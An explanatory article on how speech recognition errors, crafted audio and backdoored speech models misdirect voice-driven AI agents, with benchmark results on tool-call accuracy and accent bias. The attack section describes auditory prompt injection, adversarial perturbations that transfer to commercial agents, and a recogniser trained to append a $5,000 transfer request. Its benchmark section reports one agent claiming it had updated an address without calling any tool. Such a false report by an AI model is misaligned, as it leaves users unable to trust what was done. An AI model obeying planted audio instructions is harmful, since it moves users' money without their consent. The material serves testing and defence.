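# Speech recognition errors and crafted audio as ways to misdirect voice-driven AI agents

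## How a spoken request becomes an action

A voice agent is a system that takes spoken requests and can act on them by calling other software, for instance to send a message, unlock a door or pay a bill. It combines a large language model with a component that converts sound into a form the model can process. Often this component is a speech recogniser, a model that turns audio into written words, a task called automatic speech recognition (ASR).

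A voice-driven agent can act on words that its user never said. The cause can be an ordinary recognition error, a name that sounds like another name, a recording altered to make a model misinterpret it, or a speech model tampered with before delivery. To see where each cause enters, suppose a user says "Pay Ann Lee fifteen dollars" to a phone agent that has a contact list and a payment tool.

### From sound to numbers

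A microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal. A converter measures that signal many times a second and rounds each measurement to an integer. Each cycle of a wave needs at least two samples, as the textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* explains, so 16,000 samples a second preserve frequencies up to 8,000 hertz (cycles per second). A telephone network passes only frequencies below 4,000 hertz, which removes some of the hiss that distinguishes consonants such as f and s. At 16,000 samples a second, a two-second request becomes 32,000 integers.

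Most recognisers compress these integers before identifying words. A typical example is Whisper, an open recogniser from OpenAI that many later experiments use. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its input as a series of overlapping 25-millisecond windows, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. A Fourier transform measures the energy at each frequency within a window. A bank of 80 filters then pools that energy into bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, in imitation of human hearing. Finally, the recogniser takes the logarithm of the energy in each band, which makes the numbers depend less on how close the speaker's mouth is to the microphone.

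The two-second request is now about 200 rows of 80 numbers. Two small network layers halve the number of rows. Before the model produces any words, its encoder, the part that represents the sound, turns each remaining row into a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects 20 milliseconds of speech and the sound around it.

### How the recogniser picks the words

Write X for the acoustic features and W for a possible sequence of words. The recogniser looks for the sequence with the highest probability given the audio:

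Ŵ = argmax over W of P(W | X)

It cannot score every possible sentence, so it builds one from left to right. The probability of a whole sentence is a product of smaller ones:

P(W | X) = P(w₁ | X) × P(w₂ | w₁, X) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, X)

The decoder writes the transcript one piece at a time. The pieces are letters or fragments of words in real systems, but this explanation uses whole words for simplicity. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the decoder as essentially a language model with the audio as an extra condition, so each new word depends on both the sound and the words already written. The simplest procedure takes the most probable next word each time. Beam search, a more careful alternative, keeps several partial sentences and picks the best at the end.

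That dependence does a great deal of good. In quick speech "Pay Ann Lee" and "Pay and Lee" are close to identical, and only knowledge of how English sentences run favours the first. The same knowledge can override the sound. Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

P(W | X) ∝ P(X | W) × P(W)

The first factor on the right measures how well the sound fits the words, and the second how common the words are. Older recognisers computed the factors with separate models, while a modern decoder learns them together, but the arithmetic still illustrates the risk. As an example with invented figures, suppose a lorry passes as the user says "fifteen dollars", and the remaining sound fits "fifteen" one and a half times as well as "fifty". If "fifty dollars" was twice as common as "fifteen dollars" in the training text, the product favours "fifty" by four to three. The recogniser therefore writes a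 normal-looking sentence with the wrong amount in it.

Whisper's designers wanted context to have this influence, so during training they sometimes gave the decoder the preceding transcript, hoping it would learn to use earlier text to resolve ambiguous audio. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives a formula in which the next token depends on the encoded speech, the output so far and a set of prompt tokens. Radford and colleagues' diagram of Whisper also marks the slot for earlier text as a place for custom vocabulary. A developer could put the user's contacts there, which should make Whisper more likely to output "Ann Lee" when the user says it, but also somewhat more likely to output any other name on the list by mistake.

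A speech recognition decoder can write text that the audio doesn't support. Early versions of Whisper tended to add speakers' names that were plausible but almost always wrong. The model had learned to supply names because many transcripts in its training data included them, although 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is talking. The team removed this behavior by training the model further on transcripts without speaker names.

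Some recognisers lean less on context. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the model outputs one letter or a blank for every slice of audio, then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. A blank between the two n's is what keeps "Ann" from collapsing into "An". CTC treats each slice's output as independent of the others once the audio is given, so it learns no language model of its own, and developers usually add one when they score candidate sentences. Leaving out a correction for length, the score is

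log P(W | X) + λ log P_LM(W)

where P_LM is the probability under the added language model. The weight λ sets how strongly common phrasing can outvote the sound. Developers tune it for accuracy over a whole test set, and a setting that is best on average may still be a poor one for amounts and surnames.

### Counting the errors

The standard measure of a recogniser is word error rate (WER). Software aligns the transcript with what the speaker really said and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). It divides by the number of words actually spoken, N:

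WER = (S + D + I) / N

Transcribing "Pay Ann Lee fifteen dollars" as "Pay Ann Lee fifty dollars" substitutes one of five words, so WER = (1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20%. Transcribing it as "Pay Ann Lee fifteen dollar" gives the same 20% but would probably still lead to the correct payment. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would generally like a measure that gives more weight to content words, but have found it hard to agree on one that works for every application. Weighting all words equally is a serious limitation for a payment agent, because only a small share of the words specify the recipient and the amount.

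Differences in spelling and formatting also distort the error count. "Pay Ann Lee $15" correctly transcribes "pay Ann Lee fifteen dollars", but a word-by-word comparison counts a substitution and a deletion. Evaluators therefore convert numbers, contractions and spelling variants to a common form first. This step cut Whisper's error rate by up to half on several datasets, so two published rates are comparable only if both were calculated after the same conversion. The conversion rules should be checked when testing an agent, because a rule that treated "Lee" and "Leigh" as the same word would hide an error that sends money to the wrong person.

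### Two designs, and the call that ends both

In a cascade, the recogniser writes a transcript and a text language model acts on it. The language model receives the five words together with the developer's instructions and a description of each available tool. It then writes a tool call, a structured instruction to outside software. In the example there might be two, one to find the person and one to pay her:

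```
find_contact(name="Ann Lee")
send_payment(payee="contact_17", amount=15.00, currency="USD")
```

The values in the brackets are the arguments. An ordinary program, not the language model, moves the money. It reads the call, runs it if the format is valid, and returns the result to the model. If "fifty" appears in the transcript by mistake, it becomes 50.00 in the call and passes the format check just as the correct amount would.

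An audio language model takes sound directly as input, without needing a transcript first. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) describe how such a model can transcribe, translate, answer questions and produce structured tool calls in response to speech. The tool call looks the same as in a cascade, but the sound enters the system differently. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort current models into three schemes for taking in sound.

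With discrete tokens, software replaces each acoustic vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, which is usually built by clustering a large number of speech vectors. Speech becomes a string of code numbers, and developers enlarge the language model's vocabulary so that it can take them as input alongside text. According to the survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), models that both process and generate speech tend to use this scheme.

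Systems that use continuous features pass the encoder's vectors, without a codebook, through an adapter, a small network that converts them to the size of the language model's own word vectors. The language model then receives the converted vectors along with the text prompt. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes this as the generic architecture, in which the encoder and the language model are often both frozen, so only the adapter is trained. In the version that *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) tests, the adapter first joins every k neighbouring vectors into one longer vector. With k = 5, the 100 vectors of the payment request would become 20.

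A hybrid model feeds in both, the codebook tokens for economy and the continuous features for acoustic detail.

A simple cascade is easier to audit than an audio language model because its language model receives spoken input only as text, which a person can read in a log. In an audio language model, the equivalent input may be twenty vectors of several thousand numbers each. A product may still display a transcript, but if a separate recogniser wrote it, the transcript does not prove what led to the call.

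Despite their different architectures, the two designs may process speech in similar ways. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared audio language models with cascades built around the same text model, so that differences in reasoning ability would not affect the results. Ultravox, an open audio language model, agreed almost completely with its matching cascade when sorting news stories by topic (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also converted Ultravox's internal states into vocabulary words layer by layer and found the literal transcript emerging in them. Erasing the text information from these states worsened performance.

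Qwen2-Audio, another open model, agreed much less with its own cascade, with a kappa of 0.54 on judging sentiment, so the finding does not extend to every architecture. The tasks with the highest agreement used synthetic voices and fixed answer choices, and none involved a tool call. Some audio language models will probably make the same ordinary speech recognition errors as a cascade, but it would be unsafe to assume that a transcript-based defence will work on them unchanged.

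### Four points where the request can go wrong

The request in the example takes four forms between the user's intention and the bank's ledger. It can fail at any of these stages even when the others work as designed.

| Point | Correct state | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| What was said | The user says "Pay Ann Lee fifteen dollars" to the agent | A television beside the phone plays the sentence, and the user has said nothing |
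| What was transcribed or encoded | "fifteen" | "fifty" |
| What was understood | Fifteen dollars for the user's friend Ann Lee | The contacts hold two people with that name, and the agent selects the other one |
| What was executed | One payment of $15 | The payment service answers slowly, the agent repeats the call, and $30 leaves the account |

A better recogniser would help only with the failure in the second row. Some measurements also support the distinction between the second and third rows. Of the news stories that Ultravox and its cascade both misfiled in the same way, 81% had a correct transcript, so the error came from the language model. Elsewhere in the tests, both systems turned "mountie" into "Amante", lost the only clue to Canada, and placed the scene in New York instead of Toronto. The final answers alone would not distinguish these two kinds of failure, so someone testing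 an agent needs a record of the audio, the transcript if there is one, the call with its arguments, and the confirmed result.

The first row is the easiest to neglect, because accuracy figures cover only speech that is assumed to be meant for the machine. In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) survey the security of agents that run on phones, cars and home devices, and treat the source and authority of an instruction separately from perception. Correct recognition does not establish who spoke, whether they were addressing the agent, or whether they had any right to command it. Wang, Kang and colleagues also find that weaknesses arise at the transitions between stages, where a protection built for one stage may not work in the next. Mistakes can also persist in memory. If an agent stores "Ann Lee, usual amount fifty dollars" after a mishearing, it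 can repeat the mistake weeks later in a conversation that the recogniser transcribes perfectly.

### Chance, outsiders and suppliers

A $50 payment to Ann Lee looks the same on a bank statement whatever caused it, but the cause matters for testing because it determines what kind of evidence would be reassuring.

When noise, an accent, a poor connection or an unlucky phrase produces "fifty", the error is accidental. A developer can estimate how often such errors happen by recording enough ordinary requests under realistic conditions and counting the mistakes.

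An outsider who controls some of the audio can misdirect the agent on purpose. In Chen and colleagues' threat model, this attacker cannot see or change what the user says or types, but can alter audio that the agent will process: a video the user asks about, one participant's stream in an online meeting, or a clip the agent fetches from the web on its own. The attacker can try thousands of sounds beforehand and use only the one that works. An error rate averaged over ordinary speech therefore puts no upper limit on the attacker's success rate, so testers have to search for sounds that cause failures, as an attacker would.

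The supplier, or anyone who gains a supplier's access, controls the model. Krčo and colleagues list a compromised provider, a malicious insider and a poisoned stage of later training as possible routes to that control. Their attacker never touches the victim's audio. In one experiment, they trained a recogniser to append a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to one person's transcripts. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Random sampling and searches through odd sounds are unlikely to find a backdoor unless the tester happens to include the trigger, so the model's origin and training history become part of the evidence.

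### The vocabulary of attacks

Crafted audio is sound that someone has deliberately altered so that a model outputs something a human listener would not hear in it. Research papers also call it adversarial audio. The change to the original recording is called the perturbation. A targeted attack produces a chosen output, such as "Pay Ann Lee five hundred dollars", while an untargeted one only garbles the transcript. In auditory prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in audio that an audio language model processes for its user. This exploits the fact that such a model can receive both material to analyse and commands to follow as sound.

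A white-box attacker has the target model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can use them to calculate how each small change in the recording would raise or lower the probability of the desired output. The attacker repeats this calculation until the model produces that output. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and can only submit audio and observe the response. Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection, because audio built on one model sometimes works against another, an effect called transfer. Chen and colleagues point out that many providers publish their models or close relatives of them, and audio the team made locally also manipulated commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure. A successful attack on a public model therefore suggests that related commercial models may be vulnerable, but it does not establish whether they will fail or how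 often.

In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up. Feeding the same sound in as a file is easier because no room echo, background noise or cheap loudspeaker can distort the perturbation. Success with files therefore doesn't show that the same recording would work when played aloud in a kitchen, but it does apply directly to an agent that opens voicemails.

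The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the wanted sound with the power of the noise or perturbation. Power is the average of the squared samples, and the ratio is usually in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(P_signal / P_noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, the signal and the perturbation are equally powerful. At 20 dB the signal has a hundred times the power, and at 30 dB it has a thousand times the power and about 32 times the amplitude. The SNR used in a test can change which agent design looks better. In Billa's sentiment task, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that takes audio directly, beat the strongest cascade by 2 percentage points on clean speech but trailed by 5.6 points with a babble of other voices at 0 dB. SNR is only a rough guide to what people notice, because hearing is more sensitive at some frequencies than at others, so two perturbations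 with the same ratio can differ a good deal in how audible they are.

A wake word is the phrase that a device waits for before it treats what follows as a request. Wang and colleagues describe SELMA, a single speech-enabled language model that detects the wake word, judges whether the speech is directed at the device and transcribes it. Requiring a wake word would stop the television from triggering the payment to Ann Lee only if the programme did not include that wake word, and someone who crafts audio for a known device can put it at the start.

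## Measuring how mishearing changes what the agent does

Word error rate (WER) counts a dropped "um" and a wrong amount equally. Current recognisers look good by that measure. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper large-v3, a later version of the recogniser described above, on requests read aloud by three speech synthesisers. Its WER was 3.4 to 4.9% on clean audio, depending on the synthesiser, and 4.2 to 8.2% with added noise from places such as cars, cafés and kitchens. (The rate was nearly the same at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB as at 5 dB, so the loudness of the noise can't fully explain the increase.) The rates would probably be higher for people talking on real phones. But even with an accurate figure of 4%, a developer couldn't work out how many payments would go wrong, because that depends on which words the errors affect.

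### The action error rate

The action error rate counts outcomes instead of words. It is the share of utterances after which the agent makes a wrong call, misses a call that the user asked for, or makes a call that nobody asked for:

Action error rate = (W + M + U) / N

W is the number of utterances for which the agent called the wrong tool or passed a wrong argument, M is the number of missed tool calls, U is the number of unwanted tool calls, and N is the number of utterances in the test. An utterance counts once, even if the agent gets both the payee and the amount wrong.

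In a hypothetical test of 200 utterances, 150 ask for an action and 50 do not. If the agent makes 9 wrong calls, misses 4 calls and makes 6 unwanted calls when no action was requested, its action error rate is 19/200, or 9.5%. The unwanted calls should also be reported separately, because their rate is 6/50, or 12%. The same agent would have a lower overall error rate on a test set with a smaller share of utterances that request no action.

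A call can be correct even if its text differs from the expected call. "15" and "15.00" are the same amount, and payees are better compared by contact identifier than by spelling. Transcribing "Lee" as "Leigh" does no harm if the agent still selects the right person, but selecting the wrong person is an error even if the transcript has the right spelling.

### Running each request as text and as speech

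An agent also makes mistakes on written requests, so the action error rate alone doesn't show how many errors come from mishearing. Paired testing separates the two kinds of error. The tester takes written requests that each have a known correct tool call, makes a spoken version of each, and runs both versions through the agent with the same tools and instructions. If both versions fail, the language model is the likely cause. If only the spoken version fails, something about the audio probably caused the failure.

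A model's answers can change from run to run, so a difference between the text and speech versions is only probably due to speech. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, scored identical written questions twice and found that 7.5% of the results flipped between right and wrong, even though the models always chose the most probable next word. A tester should therefore run the text version twice as well, and attribute flips to speech only if there are more of them between text and speech than between the two text runs.

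Laskar and colleagues built their experiment on this pairing, using two public text benchmarks whose correct calls people had already checked. One was Confetti, a set of customer conversations, from which they took the 313 items that require a tool call. The other was When2Call, which tests whether a model calls tools at the right times, from which they took 300 items. Three speech synthesisers read each request in a male and a female voice, giving six versions of every item. The researchers then played these to seven models that accept audio directly: three from OpenAI, two from Google, and the open models Qwen3-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal.

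On Confetti, a program compared function names and numbers exactly and scored text values by similarity of meaning. Averaged over the six voices, the models scored between 23.1% (Gemini-2.5-Flash-Live) and 70.4% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live). The team also tested three of the models on the original text and in a cascade behind a separate recogniser, GPT-4o-Transcribe.

| Model | Text | Direct audio | Cascade | Loss from text to direct audio |
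|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 2.6 points |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 | 4.8 points |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 1.8 points |

These losses are small compared with the failures already present with text input, where GPT-Realtime-1.5 lost 36 points. The cascade was slightly better for one model and slightly worse for the other two. The largest difference, 1.5 points, corresponds to fewer than five of the 313 requests, which is too few to justify choosing one design over the other.

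The choice of voice mattered more. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 54.0 with the male voice of one Google synthesiser and 64.0 with the male voice of OpenAI's, the same as its score on text. Whisper also made the fewest recognition errors on the OpenAI synthesiser's speech, so that speech may be clearer, or an OpenAI model may have an advantage with OpenAI's voices. A test with a single voice could have found that speech lowered this model's score by ten points or not at all.

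An average loss also understates how many requests come out differently. Laskar and colleagues collected the cases in which a model made exactly the right call from text but failed on the audio. Qwen3-Omni had the smallest average loss but the most such cases, with 329 against 254 for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 229 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live. If every item ran in all six voices, 329 is about 18% of the spoken trials. Some of the gap between that 18% and the average loss of 1.8 points comes from the scoring, which gives partial credit for near matches. The rest presumably comes from requests that succeeded only as speech, some of them by luck. The team set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.6 wherever a model allowed it, so chance probably accounts for some of the failures too.

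### Which part of the call goes wrong

The team sorted the model's failures into four groups: wrongly deciding whether to use a tool at all (a decision error), choosing the wrong tool, leaving out or inventing an argument, and putting the wrong value into the right argument.

| Model | Wrong value | Wrong decision | Missing or invalid argument | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 57.2% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 11.8% |
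| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 54.3% | 37.4% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 39.5% | 30.4% | 14.6% | 15.5% |

Wrong values are the largest group of failures for every model, and the hardest to catch afterwards because the format of the call is still valid. But between a quarter and three eighths of the failures were decision errors, and it is less obvious how a better recogniser would fix those. The model may have recognised the words well enough but acted on them differently because the input was audio.

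When2Call shows the same weakness. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the best overall score, 71.9 on a measure (F1) that penalises both missed and unwanted calls, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, which led on Confetti, came fourth with 63.4. Qwen3-Omni recognised 92.7% of the spoken requests that needed a tool call, but only 43.9% of those where it should have answered, asked a question or declined. It called a tool in more than half of the latter. The corresponding figures were 85.2% and 73.1% for GPT-Realtime-1.5, and 74.1% and 58.8% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live. These figures cover only the spoken versions, so they do not establish that mishearing caused the unwanted calls; a model may make just as many when given text. An unwanted payment does the same harm to the owner of a payment agent whatever its cause, which is a good reason to report the overall action error rate alongside the failures that only speech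 causes.

Vague wording lowered scores more than speech did. When the team replaced names, dates and numbers with phrases such as "that day" or "this airport", whose meaning was still clear from the earlier conversation, Qwen3-Omni's score fell from 62.2 to 37.6 on text alone. People often speak this way, so a written test set full of complete names and dates will make an agent look better than it is, even if the tester records it with real voices.

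Many companies have logs of requests but no list of the correct tool calls to check against. Laskar and colleagues tried using GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro as judges instead, and both were more lenient when they could not see the correct call. Some of that leniency was reasonable. For example, a model that answered "Kingston" when asked for the capital of Jamaica failed when judged against the reference, which expected a database lookup, but passed without it. When the two judges disagreed, human experts sided with one 52% of the time and the other 48%. Such judges can help sort out ambiguous conversations, but amounts and account numbers need an exact comparison by an ordinary program.

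### The limits of synthetic speech

Synthetic speech makes paired testing easy because the correct tool calls carry over from the text. Laskar and colleagues describe it as an optimistic stand-in for real callers and claim only that an agent that fails on it is likely to do worse with people. Passing doesn't show that an agent will do well with people, because synthetic speech is fluent and lacks the unfinished sentences and self-corrections of real speech, such as a caller changing the amount.

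Hu and colleagues are more sceptical. They built a version of their experiment that synthesised speech and transcribed it again, but left it out of the reported runs, partly because they expected a recogniser to transcribe a machine voice almost perfectly, so that the result would mostly measure the synthesiser. Whisper's error rate of 3.4 to 4.9% on clean synthetic audio suggests that this slightly overstates recognisers' accuracy, though some of those errors may come from the synthesisers. Two experts who listened to 300 of the clips in Laskar and colleagues' set judged that 97.7% of the clean ones and 94.3% of the noisy ones kept the content of the request. A few percent of faulty clips matters when the effect under study is 1.8 to 4.8 points, so a tester should listen to every clip that appears to show mishearing.

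The Confetti test was also easier than a phone call in that each model received the earlier conversation as text and only the final request as audio. An agent on a real call has to rely on what it heard in earlier turns, including anything it misheard.

### When software rewrites the transcript

Dictation tools increasingly use a language model to tidy the recogniser's transcript before passing it to the agent. Hu and colleagues measured how much such rewriting degrades performance in a text-only test. They took written questions from six benchmarks in arithmetic, programming and general knowledge, altered them in the ways that speech and transcription would, and gave both versions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

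Compressing a conversational transcript into concise textbook form reduced accuracy the most, by 24.1% in relative terms. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, average accuracy fell from 71.8% to 45.5%. Accuracy fell partly because the rewriting changed some of the questions. A separate language model classified only 73% of the compressed versions as keeping the original meaning, and on those items alone the loss was 14.9%. The 24.1% figure is more relevant for an agent because it includes requests whose meaning changed, which is the failure to worry about.

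Milder changes reduced accuracy less. Accuracy fell by 7.4% with an unedited conversational transcript, including its "ums" and false starts, and by 4.1% with a transcript in the style of a prepared talk. Deleting the fillers from the conversational version didn't help (7.6%). In a sample of 20 questions that one model answered correctly in written form but incorrectly in conversational form, none of the errors were in arithmetic. In 11 of them, the model had dropped a fact or attached it to the wrong thing. For example, one problem stated that a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks. The model applied the limit to each of two DVDs in the written version but to both together in the conversational one, so it answered that 509 plays remained instead of 1,509. An agent could make the same kind of mistake with a request to pay two people fifteen dollars each, even if every word was transcribed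 correctly.

Qwen3-8B lost more points from compression with its reasoning mode on (33.5) than off (27.0), although this was one model on 164 questions. The rewriting also came from a prompted small language model, not a commercial dictation product, and larger agents may lose less. Still, a team whose product includes a clean-up step should run the paired test with the step on and off, and keep the raw transcript in its logs.

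In this work, swapping words for others that sound the same reduced accuracy by only 0.4%, but the swaps were too mild to show that homophones are harmless. Each question had at most three, and number words were excluded, so "four" never became "for". The swaps left 99% of the original tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) intact. A typical one turned "2 pads of paper a week" into "2 pads of paper a weak", which almost any reader can correct.

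The test also scored answers rather than actions. Mishearing Miguel as Michael doesn't change the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it could make an agent pay the wrong person if both names are in the user's contact list. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the mildness of the swaps may explain the result and that none of their tests involve an agent using tools. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would choose the right payee.

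### Real recordings and whole conversations

The best available test with real voices is small. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 12 people, including non-native English speakers, making 100 requests in ordinary surroundings, mostly on built-in microphones. ("Full-duplex" agents can listen and speak at the same time.) The requests contain hesitations, abandoned sentences and corrections, and many need several tool calls in a row. An agent passes only if it calls exactly the expected tools with every argument right, so the failure rate is close to an action error rate.

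That share was 40% for GPT-Realtime, the best of six systems, and 59% for Ultravox, the worst. GPT-Realtime still failed on 25% of requests that needed only one step. Finance was the easiest of the four subject areas, with failure rates from 4% to 32%. The same requests were not tested as text, so nobody can tell how many of these failures speech caused.

The clearest problem arose when speakers corrected themselves. In one recording, the speaker asks for a flight to Rome on June 1 and changes it to Milan on June 3 before finishing. Gemini Live 3.1 sent its search for Rome more than two seconds before the speaker stopped. A cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o also searched for Rome, which Lin and colleagues attribute to Whisper finalising the first part of the transcript before the correction arrived. GPT-Realtime passed 58.8% of the recordings with corrections, and the cascade passed 17.6%. There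 were only about twenty such recordings, so each one moves a score by around five points, but the gap is about 41 points. Fluent synthetic clips could not have revealed this gap, which may be why Laskar and colleagues found so little difference between the two designs.

Grok called a tool before the user had finished speaking in 41.6% of cases, and even GPT-Realtime did so in 10.8%. An early call wastes a little computing time if it only searches for flights, but if it makes a payment, the money has already been sent when the user finishes. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply in 22 of the 100 scenarios, but it had still called tools in 86% of those. A tester who listened to the replies without reading the tool log would wrongly record that the agent did nothing in those cases.

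This benchmark's judge, a language model, accepts numbers within 5% of the correct value. That rule catches "fifty" for "fifteen" but would accept $1,040 for $1,000, so anyone who reuses the benchmark for payments should change it.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests entire customer-service calls. It converts τ²-bench, a text benchmark in which an agent handles retail, airline and telecom requests, into 278 spoken tasks with a simulated caller. A task succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has given the caller the required information. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Three voice agents completed 31 to 51% with clear American voices, and 26 to 38% with varied accents, background noise and interruptions.

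The drop from 85% to 51% can't be attributed to speech alone, because GPT-5 is a stronger model than the ones inside the voice agents. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 54% in text, close to the best voice agent on clear audio. Laskar and colleagues compared each model with itself, which isolates mishearing better. τ-Voice, which also used synthetic voices, is more useful for showing how one error affects everything after it. Two raters reviewed 91 failed calls and found that the main obstacle was proving the caller's identity. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out letter by letter, and could then do nothing else. In one call, the agent said it had updated a shipping address but had not called any tool. Transcription errors were the first serious mistake in 26 of the 91 calls, and the agent's own errors of logic were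 the first in 29.

These scores go out of date quickly. When *τ-Voice* appeared in March, its best agent scored 38% under realistic conditions. By October, GPT Live 1, with GPT-6 Astra reasoning in the background, had scored 81.7% on the public leaderboard reproduced in *Jarvis* (2026). The leaderboard's figures for the three original agents match their realistic scores, so the comparison seems fair. A recent product does not guarantee the improvement, since GPT-Realtime 2 scored 42.4% and a conventional cascade 31.2%. *Jarvis* also reports 69 passes out of 100 for its own system on Lin and colleagues' recordings.

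The software around a speech model can matter as much as the model. *Jarvis* kept the same speech and reasoning models, replaced only the program that coordinates them, and raised the number of completed τ-Voice tasks from 29 to 192 out of 278. The developer was testing its own product against a rival's, but a difference that large means a speech model's published score is a poor guide to how an agent built on it will perform. A tester therefore has to measure the assembled agent.

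*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 6,000 synthetic requests in English and six Indian languages. In its tests, cascades did better than models that take audio directly, whereas the reverse was true on Lin and colleagues' recordings. Even the best cascade filled in only 60.6% of arguments correctly on average in English. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) covers users who withdraw a request, add to it or change its priority while the agent is still working. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) uses Lin and colleagues' recordings alongside a set of fluent synthetic speech. This combination is worth copying because the recordings contain hesitations and every synthetic item can have a matching text version.

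### From one field to a whole request

A per-field accuracy that sounds high can leave a poor rate for whole requests. Suppose a payment has four critical fields (the payee, the amount, the account to pay from and the date), and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one field is wrong is

1 − 0.97⁴ = 1 − 0.885 = 0.115

or about 11.5% of requests. Nor does a WER of 3% imply 97% accuracy per field. A field may run to several words, and if a WER of 3.4% fell evenly and independently on every word, a three-word field would come through intact only about 90% of the time.

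Errors in the four fields are rarely fully independent. A bad line, a passing lorry or an unfamiliar accent affects all four at once, so errors are concentrated in fewer requests. The individual accuracies still limit the share of requests containing an error to between 3%, if all four fields always failed together, and 12%, if no two ever did. The independent estimate is near the top of that range, so it is a sensible planning figure when nothing better is available.

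When errors bunch together in some calls, the overall share of requests with a wrong field falls, but the share in those calls rises. In an invented example, nine calls in ten come over good lines, where each field is right 99% of the time, and one in ten comes over a bad line, where each field is right 79% of the time. The average per field is still 97%, and the share of requests with a wrong field falls to about 9.7%, but that share is 4% on the good lines and 61% on the bad one. A tester who records only the average per field would miss this difference, so the results need to keep all the fields of a request together, along with the conditions of the call.

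Fields can also depend on each other through the agent's software. If the agent looks up a saved account for the payee it heard, one wrong name produces two wrong fields. If the bank checks that the name and account number match, a wrong name may stop the payment, and the user ends up with no payment instead of a wrong one. The calculation covers only errors in the values. The decision errors in Laskar and colleagues' breakdown, where the agent acts when it shouldn't or fails to act when it should, are additional.

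## Testing who is misheard and when words are invented

In the last example, one call in ten came over a bad line. An unfamiliar accent or a speech impairment can also raise the error rate, but calling back does not help because the caller's speech will be the same. An agent can also act when the caller has said nothing, if the recogniser transcribes silence or noise as a sentence. Neither problem is visible in average accuracy figures.

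### Why error rates differ between speakers

A recogniser learns which sounds go with which words from its training recordings, so it does best with pronunciations that are common in them. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) linked errors in four commercial recognisers to particular features of pronunciation. For example, some speakers pronounce "pen" like "pin", and others leave off the last consonant of "test", which can come out as "tess".

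An unfamiliar pronunciation also gives common phrasing more influence. In the invented example of the fifteen-dollar payment, a passing lorry obscured the sound so much that the recogniser chose the more common "fifty". A rare accent could have the same effect in a quiet room. With an accent well represented in the recordings, the sound might fit "fifteen" ten times as well as "fifty", more than enough to outweigh a phrase twice as common.

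The best-known measurement of such a gap is now dated. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 snippets from each group, matched by speaker age, gender and snippet length. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser performed best, with rates of 27% and 15%. The groups differed far more in their share of very bad transcripts, with a WER above 50% for 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers'.

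To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 short phrases that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said in identical words. Error rates for the Black speakers were still about twice as high on most systems, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. Black speakers' transcripts were even slightly more predictable overall to public language models of the time, though some phrases were less so. For example, "he a pastor", a normal sentence in African American English, had a perplexity (roughly the number of plausible next words at each step) of 305 under GPT-2, against 67 for "he's a pastor". The commercial systems' own language models were hidden, so this part of the argument relies on public models as substitutes. The team concluded that the errors came mainly from how the recognisers handled pronunciation and rhythm, probably because their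 training data contained too little speech from Black Americans.

The white speakers came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region could account for some of the difference. Scott and colleagues avoided that problem by testing only speakers from the Pacific Northwest, who all read the same word list. The average WER was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. The gap varied widely by product and was ten percentage points for Apple and zero for IBM. The experiment suggests that region doesn't explain the whole difference, but it can't establish how large the rest is because it tested only four people in each group and used products from 2022.

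### What has changed since then

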